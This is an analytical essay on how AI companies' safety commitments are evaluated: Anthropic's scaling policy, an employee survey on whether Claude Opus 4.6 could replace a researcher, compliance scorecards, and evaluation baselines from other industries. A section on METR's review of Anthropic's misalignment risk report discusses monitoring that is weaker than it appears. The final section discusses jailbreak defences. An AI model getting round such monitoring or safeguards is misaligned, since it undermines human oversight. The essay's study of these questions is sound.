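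A company can guard against this by publishing the cutoff in advance. Anthropic used to apply stronger protections whenever it couldn't rule out the need for them, which was roughly equivalent to setting a low cutoff.

Version 3.0 instead attaches fewer consequences to the finding. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports, because it now only has to describe the risk, rather than show that it has met a standard. But an honest report may not change much. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that admits unacceptable risk but defends deploying anyway would provoke anything like the reaction to an actual pause.

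An escape clause that lets a company go ahead because its rivals are already dangerous gives it a reason to argue that its own model adds very little risk, even when that isn't true. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report that relies partly on this argument. That is a useful check, though board members also have a stake in the company's success.

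### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The results of its automated tests were no longer clear, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the model's system card, Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Some employees' first answers suggested it could, but after Anthropic followed up to clarify what they meant, none of the 16 thought so.

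Following up was reasonable, since people can disagree about what it takes to "replace" a researcher. But Anthropic's own staff asked the follow-up question, and the company would have faced heavier obligations if the answer had stayed yes. If they went back only to the employees who had said yes, the count could only fall, because nobody would discover a mistaken no. Anthropic also had not said beforehand how many yes answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold.

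Zero out of 16 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if Anthropic had picked the employees at random, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff believing the model could do the job. (If 17% believed it, there would be a 0.83^16, or 5%, chance of finding nobody in a sample of 16.) A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct an error that most employees share.

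METR found an error of this kind in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had nothing obvious to gain from the mistake, since METR paid them by the hour. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings.

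METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the uncertainty ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits seemed to be 4% faster. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which it would have helped them most. The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust impressions, even those of skilled people who have just done the work.

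Anthropic's survey relied on impressions too. The same employees estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their own productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%. If they made the same mistake as METR's developers, they overestimated the model, which would have pushed them toward saying it could replace a researcher, while the company's interests pushed them the other way. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out, and nobody can tell from the final count which was larger.

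### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside organization, reviewed that claim in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

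If an observer had registered the criterion "an independent reviewer agrees that the risk is low", Anthropic would have passed, even though the reviewer doubted much of the company's argument. A pass based on limited capabilities also stops being valid as the models improve, whereas one based on good safeguards might last longer. Under a better criterion, the reviewer would assess each reason for judging the risk low separately, and say whether the risk would still be low if the models were much more capable.

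METR also has a stake. It helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy, and it needs companies to show it private material. Both facts might make it a gentler reviewer, so the criticisms in the October review are more credible, but a sceptic has some reason to discount its agreement that the risk was low.

### Critics and rivals

People can become biased just by being given a side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and others on behalf of the accused student. The researchers told all of them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they had been given. An employee at an AI company and a researcher at a watchdog group could both sincerely try to be fair and still show the same bias.

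Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone's job caused their opinion. Spamann (2024) notes that practising lawyers overestimate their own side's chances, but also have some choice of which side to work for. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are manageable is more likely to join an AI company, and someone who doesn't is more likely to join a group that campaigns against such a company. Each will then tend to interpret the evidence as their employer does, whether or not the employer has influenced them.

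Critics have practical interests as well. A watchdog that finds a violation gets press coverage, and one that finds none usually doesn't. Campaigners for binding regulation can use every broken promise as an argument that voluntary commitments don't work. Writers who have made public predictions want them to come true. Mowshowitz, for example, promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for long enough and at a high enough cost, and he now has to decide whether the pause it announced in November qualifies. He wrote that criterion himself, and his reputation depends on the answer.

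Competitor clauses in some safety frameworks make rival companies judges of one another. OpenAI can gain more freedom under its own framework by concluding that a rival is careless, and Anthropic can do so by concluding that a rival is about to catch up. The rival has little chance to respond to either conclusion.

The parties are not equally unreliable, because a stake does the most damage when the party that has it also controls the evidence. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word when it says that internal tests found no dangerous ability, but anyone could read OpenAI's framework and check The Midas Project's argument that OpenAI had broken it.

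### Possible remedies

One of the easiest remedies is to have the judges list the weaknesses in their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had new pairs of students bargain over the motorcycle lawsuit, and asked some of them to do this first. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In the team's related experiments, merely warning students about the bias did not bring the two sides' guesses closer together.

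An AI company could require whoever recommends classifying a model as below a threshold to write down the best evidence that it is above. Karnofsky says Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections had a similar benefit, because gathering everything in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. But while students who listed weaknesses in a classroom exercise had no reason to hide them, a company can choose to list only the weaknesses it is comfortable admitting.

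A company that writes its own threshold and then applies it can settle every doubtful word in its own favour, as OpenAI did when it explained what it had meant by its misalignment safeguards. An independent judge would have to work from the text, but couldn't repair a threshold that the company had set too high. A judge who depends on the company for the next contract may also come to share the company's interests.

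In blind coding, judges assess work without knowing whose it is. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) applied the idea to scientific evidence on politically divisive questions. In AI governance, someone could remove company names from safety frameworks before people grade them, or mix a model's research with work by junior staff and ask experts to grade it all without knowing which is which. Blinding would help only partly with frameworks, because anyone who knows the field will recognise Anthropic's from the phrase "ASL-3". It is also useless for a unique event such as the decision to drop the pause commitment, which no judge could assess without knowing who made it.

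In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Uhlmann did something like this when he took part in the repeat of his own experiments and helped produce evidence against his earlier theory. Karnofsky and Habryka could have done something similar in 2023 by writing down which changes to the RSP would count as breaking a promise. They would probably have discovered that they understood the word "commitment" differently. But the method takes time and some goodwill on both sides, and opponents may agree only on tests that neither thinks very important. They can also share a mistake, as developers and outside experts did in METR's trial when both groups expected AI to save time.

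Outside review comes closest to solving the problem of private evidence, if the reviewer can see that evidence. Version 3.0 required an independent review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. An outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but a company can follow its procedures and still reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them. Even a well-funded reviewer is limited by the state of the science, and can't reliably test for misalignment if nobody has a reliable test.

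For a staff survey like the one on Opus 4.6, several of these remedies could work together. Before the model was ready, Anthropic and one of its critics would agree on the wording of the question and on how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. An outside group would choose the employees at random, collect their answers anonymously, and follow up with those who said no as well as those who said yes. Researchers would also grade unlabelled work by the model and by junior staff, and a rule written in advance would determine which result prevailed if the survey and the grading disagreed. All this would take much longer than a round of conversations. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so it would have needed to start preparing almost as soon as Opus 4.5 was out.

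## How scorecards grade AI companies, and when their rules were written

Outsiders who can't see a company's private evidence can still grade what it publishes. Several groups do this with scorecards, which rate companies against a rubric (a list of indicators with scoring rules and weights). A rubric applies the same rules to every company, so a judge can't easily be lenient with one and strict with another. But a group that chooses the rules after seeing what the companies did can affect the ranking, even unintentionally.

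### From a promise to a percentage

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues went through five steps that most scorecards share. Here is how they handled Anthropic's promise to protect its model weights:

1. They split the promise into three indicators: whether the company secures the weights themselves, runs a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it.
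2. They defined the evidence. Only information that the company itself had published counted, and they stopped gathering it at the end of 2024. General cybersecurity measures did not count, because the promise was about weights.
3. They scored each indicator 1 or 0. Anthropic earned the first two points but lost the third, because its policy described access controls without specifying that they covered weights.
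4. They weighted the indicators. All 30 in the rubric counted equally.
5. They added up the points. Anthropic had 24 out of 30, or 80%.

With 16 companies, this came to 480 decisions. Two team members made each decision independently and agreed on 363 (a kappa of about 0.5, if both awarded points about half the time). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The average was about 53%, though the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives 52%. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

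Much of the disagreement between the two scorers came from the vague wording of the promises. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The team had decided to credit a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it. OpenAI lost the point for empowering its "trust and safety teams" because the scorers found no mention of a team by that name, although it had a Safety and Security Committee. Both decisions are defensible, but another team could easily have decided the opposite in each case.

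### What would earn full marks

A company can keep a promise completely and still get a mediocre grade. The Midas Project (2025) announced its grades for the sixteen original Seoul signatories nine days after their deadline for publishing safety frameworks. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment publicly and six had succeeded. Yet the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. The grades combine whether companies kept their promise with the quality of their frameworks, and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company. Its count of ten covers only whether companies kept their promise.

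SaferAI sets a much higher standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, using seven levels from 0% (the framework never mentions the practice) to 100% (exemplary). A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider". In the latest revision, from 2026, Anthropic leads with 34%, OpenAI has 33% and Cohere is last with 8%. The median is 18%.

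To see what was achievable, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score any company had earned on each criterion. An imaginary company that adopted all these practices would score 54%, three times the median. This figure is useful because it is based on what AI companies have committed to, rather than on what airlines do. At least one company was willing to commit to each practice, although none has tried adopting all of them together, and the burdens might add up. The imaginary company would do best on governance, scoring 75% against a median of 20%. It would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, so companies that copied one another's best practices would still score low there.

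The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across the six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

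For safety frameworks, one of the six areas, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. They gave Anthropic a B-. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, which would be an F in most American schools. Part of the gap may come from timing, because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the institute's reviewers saw evidence up to June 2026. But most of it probably comes from what each group considers good enough. Both scorecards rank Anthropic's framework first, but these are not independent findings because the scorecards share indicators and evidence.

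### When a company publishes nothing

If a company publishes nothing about a practice, outsiders can't tell whether it has neglected the practice or just not disclosed it. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 in both cases. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a 0 on the other seven doesn't show that a company broke its word. This matters most for model weight security, where 11 of the 16 companies scored 0 and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

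When a promise didn't apply to a company, the team usually awarded the point. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it got all four points for watermarking. Palantir got full marks for securing model weights because, as far as the team knew, it did not develop frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had described some of their security practices, got 67%.

Giving companies points for promises that don't apply to them changes one of the study's main results. The average score for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the full results, and Palantir's full marks account for the whole difference. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from promises that didn't apply to it. If the team had excluded inapplicable indicators, Palantir would have scored 30% instead of 47%, and Anthropic's score would have fallen from 80% to 77%, level with Google's.

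Stelling and colleagues have a better case for scoring omissions as 0, because they grade documents rather than conduct. A framework is supposed to show outsiders what a company will do, so an omission is a flaw in the framework. They acknowledge that a company with strong private practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

However, their ranking omits companies that publish no framework. They name six Seoul signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Inflection. If each of the six counted as 0%, the median would fall from 18% to 13.5%.

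The Future of Life Institute avoids part of the problem by leaving out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their spending on protecting model weights. Wang's team marks companies down for not disclosing this. The institute also sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine answered this year. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered, so a company that didn't can lose points both on that indicator and on others where its answers could have filled gaps. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition. Its score fell to 0.65, from 1.17 in the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), on a scale where a C is 2.0. The published grades don't show how much of that fall was due to xAI's silence.

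Disclosure also depends on where a company is based. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave failing grades to two Chinese companies, but noted that it was scoring them on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture. Chinese companies also had less need for voluntary policies because China already regulated advanced AI. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules, which should help them interpret a missing document, though they still won't know what it would have contained.

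### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose Company A scores 90 on disclosure and 30 on security, while Company B scores 60 and 65. If disclosure counts for 70% of the total and security for 30%, A's total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. Other weights give a different winner:

| Weight on disclosure / security | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 72 | 61.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 30 / 70 | 48 | 63.5 |

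Company A scores higher only if disclosure gets more than about 54% of the weight, so two people could agree on every fact about both companies and still disagree about which is safer.

Even equal weighting requires a choice about what to count equally. Wang and colleagues gave each indicator the same weight, so the commitment to public reporting, with seven indicators, made up 23% of the total, while the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, with two, made up 7%. With this weighting, Google (77%) beat Microsoft (73%). The team also published scores for each of the eight commitments, and if each commitment counts equally, Microsoft (74%) beats Google (72%). The average for all companies also drops from 53% to 49%, from just over half of the rubric to just under half.

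The top of SaferAI's ranking is just as sensitive to the choice of weights. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on treating risks and on governance. Stelling and colleagues give each area a quarter of the total, which puts Anthropic one point ahead. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the rest shared equally among the other three areas, OpenAI would lead. But OpenAI scores higher than Cohere in all four areas, so no choice of weights could put Cohere ahead. A scorecard would be more informative if it marked which rankings hold under any weights.

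The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters within an area. This uses the reviewers' expertise, but two reviewers who agree on the evidence can give different grades, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute then gives each of the six areas equal weight. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, and its overall grade would fall from a C+ to a C if that area counted for half of the total.

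Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, advise against giving a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. For graders who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying three category scores:

overall grade = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

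Multiplying prevents a company from making up for a terrible score in one category with excellent scores in others. In the example above, B would win with 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, compared with 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 for A. But the weights in this formula can't affect a ranking, because they multiply every company's score by the same amount, w₁ × w₂ × w₃. To make one category matter more, a grader would have to raise that category's score to a higher power.

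### When the authors wrote the rules

Alaga and colleagues published their rubric in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit and five months before the deadline. Only four companies had a framework at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025, so eight companies could have read the rubric before publishing their own frameworks.

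The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, but its grades are loosely defined. A framework gets a C, for example, if it shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes". Alaga and colleagues list this subjectivity as one of the rubric's limitations. They graded only imaginary frameworks, but they suggest three ways to grade real ones: surveying experts, having experts revise their grades after discussing one another's reasons, or hiring auditors with access to private information. Auditors would also be best able to handle missing evidence, if the company cooperated.

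Wang and colleagues wrote a much more precise rubric, but much later. They took each indicator word for word from the commitments, which prevented them from inventing new demands. However, they worked out the detailed scoring criteria during scoring, as disagreements arose. In 2023, for example, OpenAI couldn't have known from the promise to empower trust and safety teams that the scorers would look for a team with that name.

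SaferAI's criteria come from a risk-management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, after the Seoul promise and the first company frameworks. The underlying practices are much older, which left Stelling and colleagues less room to pick criteria that fitted their opinion of AI companies, but they chose the weights themselves. They also narrowed what they graded, from all of a company's public documents in SaferAI's 2024 edition to only its framework in the new one. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

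The Future of Life Institute comes closest to publishing its rubric before grading. It kept all but two of its indicators from the winter edition of December 2025 and gathered evidence until June 2026, so companies had about six months to see most of what it would grade. But they couldn't know how much weight each reviewer would give each indicator.

The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use of AI. The institute announced the additions openly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, in the same edition, the institute's reviewers accused four companies of "moving the goalposts" on their pledges. Even when announced openly, the additions make editions harder to compare. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta scored higher in the summer. The others may have behaved worse, but they were also graded on two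 new indicators and by a panel with a new reviewer. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the cutoff of 2.3, but that difference is far too small to mean anything. The institute could make its editions easier to compare by also asking the returning reviewers to grade companies on the old indicators alone.

| Rubric | When its authors wrote it | What companies could see first | How it treats missing evidence | Changes between editions |
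|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Detailed criteria during scoring | The 2023 promises, but not the detailed criteria | Scores 0 | Only one edition |
| Stelling and colleagues | After the Seoul promise, from a 2025 risk-management framework | An earlier edition; G42 also had SaferAI's help | Scores 0, but leaves out companies with no framework | Narrower range of documents |
| The Midas Project | Requirements from May 2024; letter grades from February 2025 | The Seoul promise | Counts only public fulfilment | Judged one deadline |
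| Future of Life Institute | 35 of 37 indicators before the summer 2026 edition | Those 35 indicators, but not the reviewers' weights | Leaves out rarely disclosed practices; reviewers judge the rest | Two new indicators, one new reviewer |
| Alaga and colleagues | September 2024, before most frameworks | The whole rubric | Recommends a penalty | Only one edition |

### Judging an initiative by a rubric written afterwards

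A rubric written after the fact can still support many conclusions. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company is willing to accept, and readers can check those scores against the quotations that Stelling and colleagues published with each one. Such a rubric can also distinguish companies whose performance differs widely. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 White House indicators and Apple satisfied four, a gap that no reasonable change to the scoring rules would close.

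The study is much weaker as a verdict on the initiative itself because, as with Anthropic's policy, nobody had set a standard for success in 2023. Supporters can cite OpenAI's 83% and critics can cite the 17% for weight security, both accurately.

Suppose the White House had published the rubric with the commitments and said they would count as a success if three-quarters of the signatories scored at least 70% by the end of 2024. Only four of the 16 did, so the commitments would have failed. Palantir could have asked in 2023 how to score promises that didn't apply to it, and the White House could have chosen a rule before anyone knew whose score it would raise. And if a company scored zero on insider threats because it published nothing, even though it knew this would lose it a point, readers would have more reason to suspect that it had nothing good to report.

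Researchers who didn't write a rubric before a company made its promise can still write one before they look at most of the evidence. Wang and colleagues could have developed their criteria on four companies, published them, and then applied them unchanged to the other twelve. The Future of Life Institute has an easier task because it grades companies twice a year. It could publish the weights for its next edition now, so that companies that thought them unfair would have to object before they knew their grades.

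## How to tell whether an initiative made a difference

A company can score well on a rubric for things it would have done anyway, such as describing what its models can do. To find out whether the White House commitments changed anything, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them (the baseline). Evaluators call the difference additionality.

Suppose a company satisfied 25 of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators at the end of 2024, but had already satisfied 20 of them before it signed. Its compliance score is 83%, but signing can explain at most five of the 30 indicators, or 17%. Even those five may have had another cause, such as customers who wanted better security.

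An evaluator also needs a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the initiative should produce its result. For a safety framework to reduce misuse, the company has to adopt safeguards it would not otherwise have adopted. The safeguards have to stop people who would have misused the model, and those people must have no equally capable model to turn to. If any of these steps fails, the framework won't reduce misuse, even if the company follows it faithfully.

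### Forty fewer deaths in Connecticut

In 1955 a record 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered an unusually severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives. He was assuming that without the crackdown, 324 people would have died again.

In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) gave several reasons to doubt that baseline. The weather might have been drier in 1956, or more drivers might have bought seat belts. Deaths also varied a lot from year to year, and the 1956 drop was only slightly larger than drops in other years. Most importantly, Ribicoff had acted because 1955 was so bad. If someone rolls two dice until she gets an eleven, her next roll will probably be lower, whatever she does in between. In the same way, deaths would probably have fallen after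 a record year even without a crackdown.

A longer series of figures gave the governor more support. Deaths had risen unevenly before 1955 and fell every year afterwards, and Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good. He advised officials to look at earlier figures before starting a reform, and to wait a year or two if a temporary extreme could explain any later improvement. Few people would want to wait after a serious AI accident, but a government that passes a law after a year with many AI incidents can at least use the average of several years as its baseline instead of the worst one.

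Campbell thought officials often avoid good evaluations because they have promised their reform will work. He called them "trapped administrators" and offered them ironic advice on how to guarantee a favourable result, such as collecting testimonials from grateful participants. His "experimental administrators" instead argue that the problem is important and that they will keep trying until something works. Such an official might promise to try one policy for five years and name the policy that will replace it if nothing improves.

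Karnofsky partly fits the second description, since he saw the RSP as a first version and replaced the parts he thought were doing harm. But Anthropic had not said in 2023 what results would lead it to replace the pause commitment, or what it would replace it with. Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge policies rather than the people running them, because officials who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements. Much of the debate over the RSP was about whether Anthropic could be trusted, which is a fair question, but such a debate is a poor way to find out whether the policy had worked.

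### What companies were already doing

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. By 2015, 781 organisations had joined. Most had to publish a plan for meeting each pledge, and the government asked for a progress report every year.

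The Deal covered the whole country, so researchers had no similar place without it for comparison. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, used the companies' own plans to estimate what they would have done anyway. Two researchers judged each plan separately and then compared their judgements, with a third to settle disagreements. A plan to put 10% more vegetables in a company's dishes by a future date would count as likely due to the Deal. The researchers did not credit the Deal with calorie cuts that a company said it had been making for years.

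The team used the same method in *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015).

| Pledges | Actions in the plans | Likely due to the Deal | Possibly due to the Deal | Already done or under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 312 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Physical activity | 877 | 15% | 34% | 52% |

Of the organisations that promised to encourage walking and cycling, 41% listed changing rooms, showers or lockers, but the researchers didn't attribute any of these to the Deal. The share of actions likely due to the Deal was even lower for alcohol (11%) and health at work (7%), according to the team's overview, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018). One business representative told the researchers that with such a long list of pledges, "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

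These figures depend heavily on how the middle category is counted. From the same table, a supporter could say that up to 63% of the food actions were new, and a critic could say that up to 74% were old. Anyone who registers a criterion for additionality therefore needs to decide beforehand how to count the doubtful cases.

The method also relies on what companies chose to write. Knai and colleagues took the plans at face value, which they thought favoured the Deal, since companies had little reason to understate their achievements. However, some companies may have started early because they knew the Deal was coming, and the researchers would have counted those actions as already under way. In support of their method, they noted that 96% of the 2013 progress reports were consistent with the original plans. This suggests companies reported doing what they had planned, but it doesn't test whether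 the researchers were right about why the companies acted.

The Deal's theory of change was weak at two points. Companies did few new things, and those were mostly of a kind that achieves little, so they may not have improved anyone's health. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 places on the group that oversaw the Deal, and many of the pledges involved giving people information, which rarely changes behaviour by itself.

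Poor records made all this harder to study. The Department of Health told the researchers that when an organisation filed a new report in 2014, it had overwritten the 2013 one. A separate study of the alcohol pledges by Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, *The Public Health Responsibility deal* (2015), found that about 14% of the 2014 reports on alcohol were identical to the previous year's.

### Two baselines for salt

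An earlier British programme was also voluntary but has a much better reputation. From the early 2000s the Food Standards Agency ran public campaigns about salt and persuaded food companies to use less of it. Knai and colleagues credit this programme with a 16% fall in average salt intake. The Deal then replaced it with a system that gave companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets.

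*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) used urine samples to compare salt intake before and during the Deal. Men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year between 2003 and 2010, but by only 0.11 grams a year under the Deal. Among women, the annual decline slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07.

Whether the Deal succeeded depends on the baseline. At those rates, after seven years men would be eating about 0.8 grams less salt a day than when the Deal began, but about 0.6 grams more than if the earlier trend had continued. An evaluator who assumed intake would otherwise have stayed the same would count the fall as a success. Laverty and colleagues assumed the earlier trend would have continued, and estimated that the Deal had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer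 by 2018.

Other scientists disagreed about that assumption in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Alun Hughes of University College London found it plausible but "impossible to verify". Tom Sanders of King's College London suggested that salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. If companies had made the easiest cuts first, progress would have slowed under any scheme. Graham MacGregor of Queen Mary University of London had no such doubts and blamed the Deal for damaging a programme that had once led the world.

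The earlier programme's 16% has the same weakness as Ribicoff's 40 lives, because it includes any fall that would have happened without the programme. The programme also combined public campaigns with company agreements, so the figure doesn't show how much the agreements contributed. Still, progress slowed when the government loosened its supervision, which is some evidence that voluntary agreements work better when someone outside the industry sets and checks the targets. That evidence would be stronger if researchers had chosen the baseline in 2011.

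The starting date for measuring change can matter as much as the trend. In the United States, 16 large food manufacturers formally agreed in May 2010 to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012 than they had in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*. Any reduction between 2007 and 2010 counted toward the target, although it came before the agreement. Similarly, an AI company could promise in 2027 to double its safety staff from the 2024 level after already hiring most of the additional people.

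### Chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care

Researchers can build a better baseline when some companies join a programme and others don't. The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Its trade association required every member to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. The rules required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Companies assessed themselves, and a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

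The chemical industry was becoming cleaner anyway, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, as Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made Responsible Care look good. When King and Lenox compared members with non-members, they found in one analysis that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. In a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, they found no clear effect.

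In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that the second result might only reflect poor data, because few plants had changed their membership status and the figures for changes in output were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assembled their own data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies, covering 1988 to 2001, and used each plant's number of employees as a rough measure of its output.

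In the raw comparison, air pollution from Responsible Care members, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for the size of the workforce, fell by 11.8% a year, while non-members' fell by 2.6%. The initiative may not explain this gap, because members differed from non-members in many ways, including the size of their plants and what they produced. They had also chosen to join, perhaps because they were planning to clean up anyway.

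To deal with that choice, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly make the Louisiana plant any cleaner. If plants that enter the programme for such reasons pollute as much as similar plants outside it, membership probably isn't reducing pollution. (This assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one of a company's plants to another.)

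With these adjustments, the members' advantage disappeared. In some analyses, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, about as much as a typical year's improvement. The result applies only to the programme as it was before 2002, when companies faced neither outside certification nor penalties for poor performance. The industry made a similar point in response to the earlier findings, telling the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification.

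Comparing AI companies that signed a commitment with those that didn't could mislead in the same way. Careful companies may be more likely to sign, which would make the commitment look effective, or companies with a poor reputation may sign to improve it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that when nearly every company in a concentrated industry joins at about the same time, researchers can hardly identify the effect. The Seoul commitments come close to this, because most leading Western developers signed.

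### Would Anthropic have resisted jailbreaks anyway?

Karnofsky gives a plausible theory of change for his claim that the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. He says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. Many teams then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have prioritized this work, leaving the models poorly protected.

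Karnofsky was well placed to see this, since he began advising on the policy about a year after Anthropic adopted it, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025. But his evidence has some features of the grateful testimonials that Campbell warned about. People tend to give more favourable testimonials when they are named, when the organisation will keep influencing their lives, and when they offer judgements instead of facts that others can check. Karnofsky wrote under his own name about his employer, and his claim about what Anthropic would have done without the RSP is a judgement.

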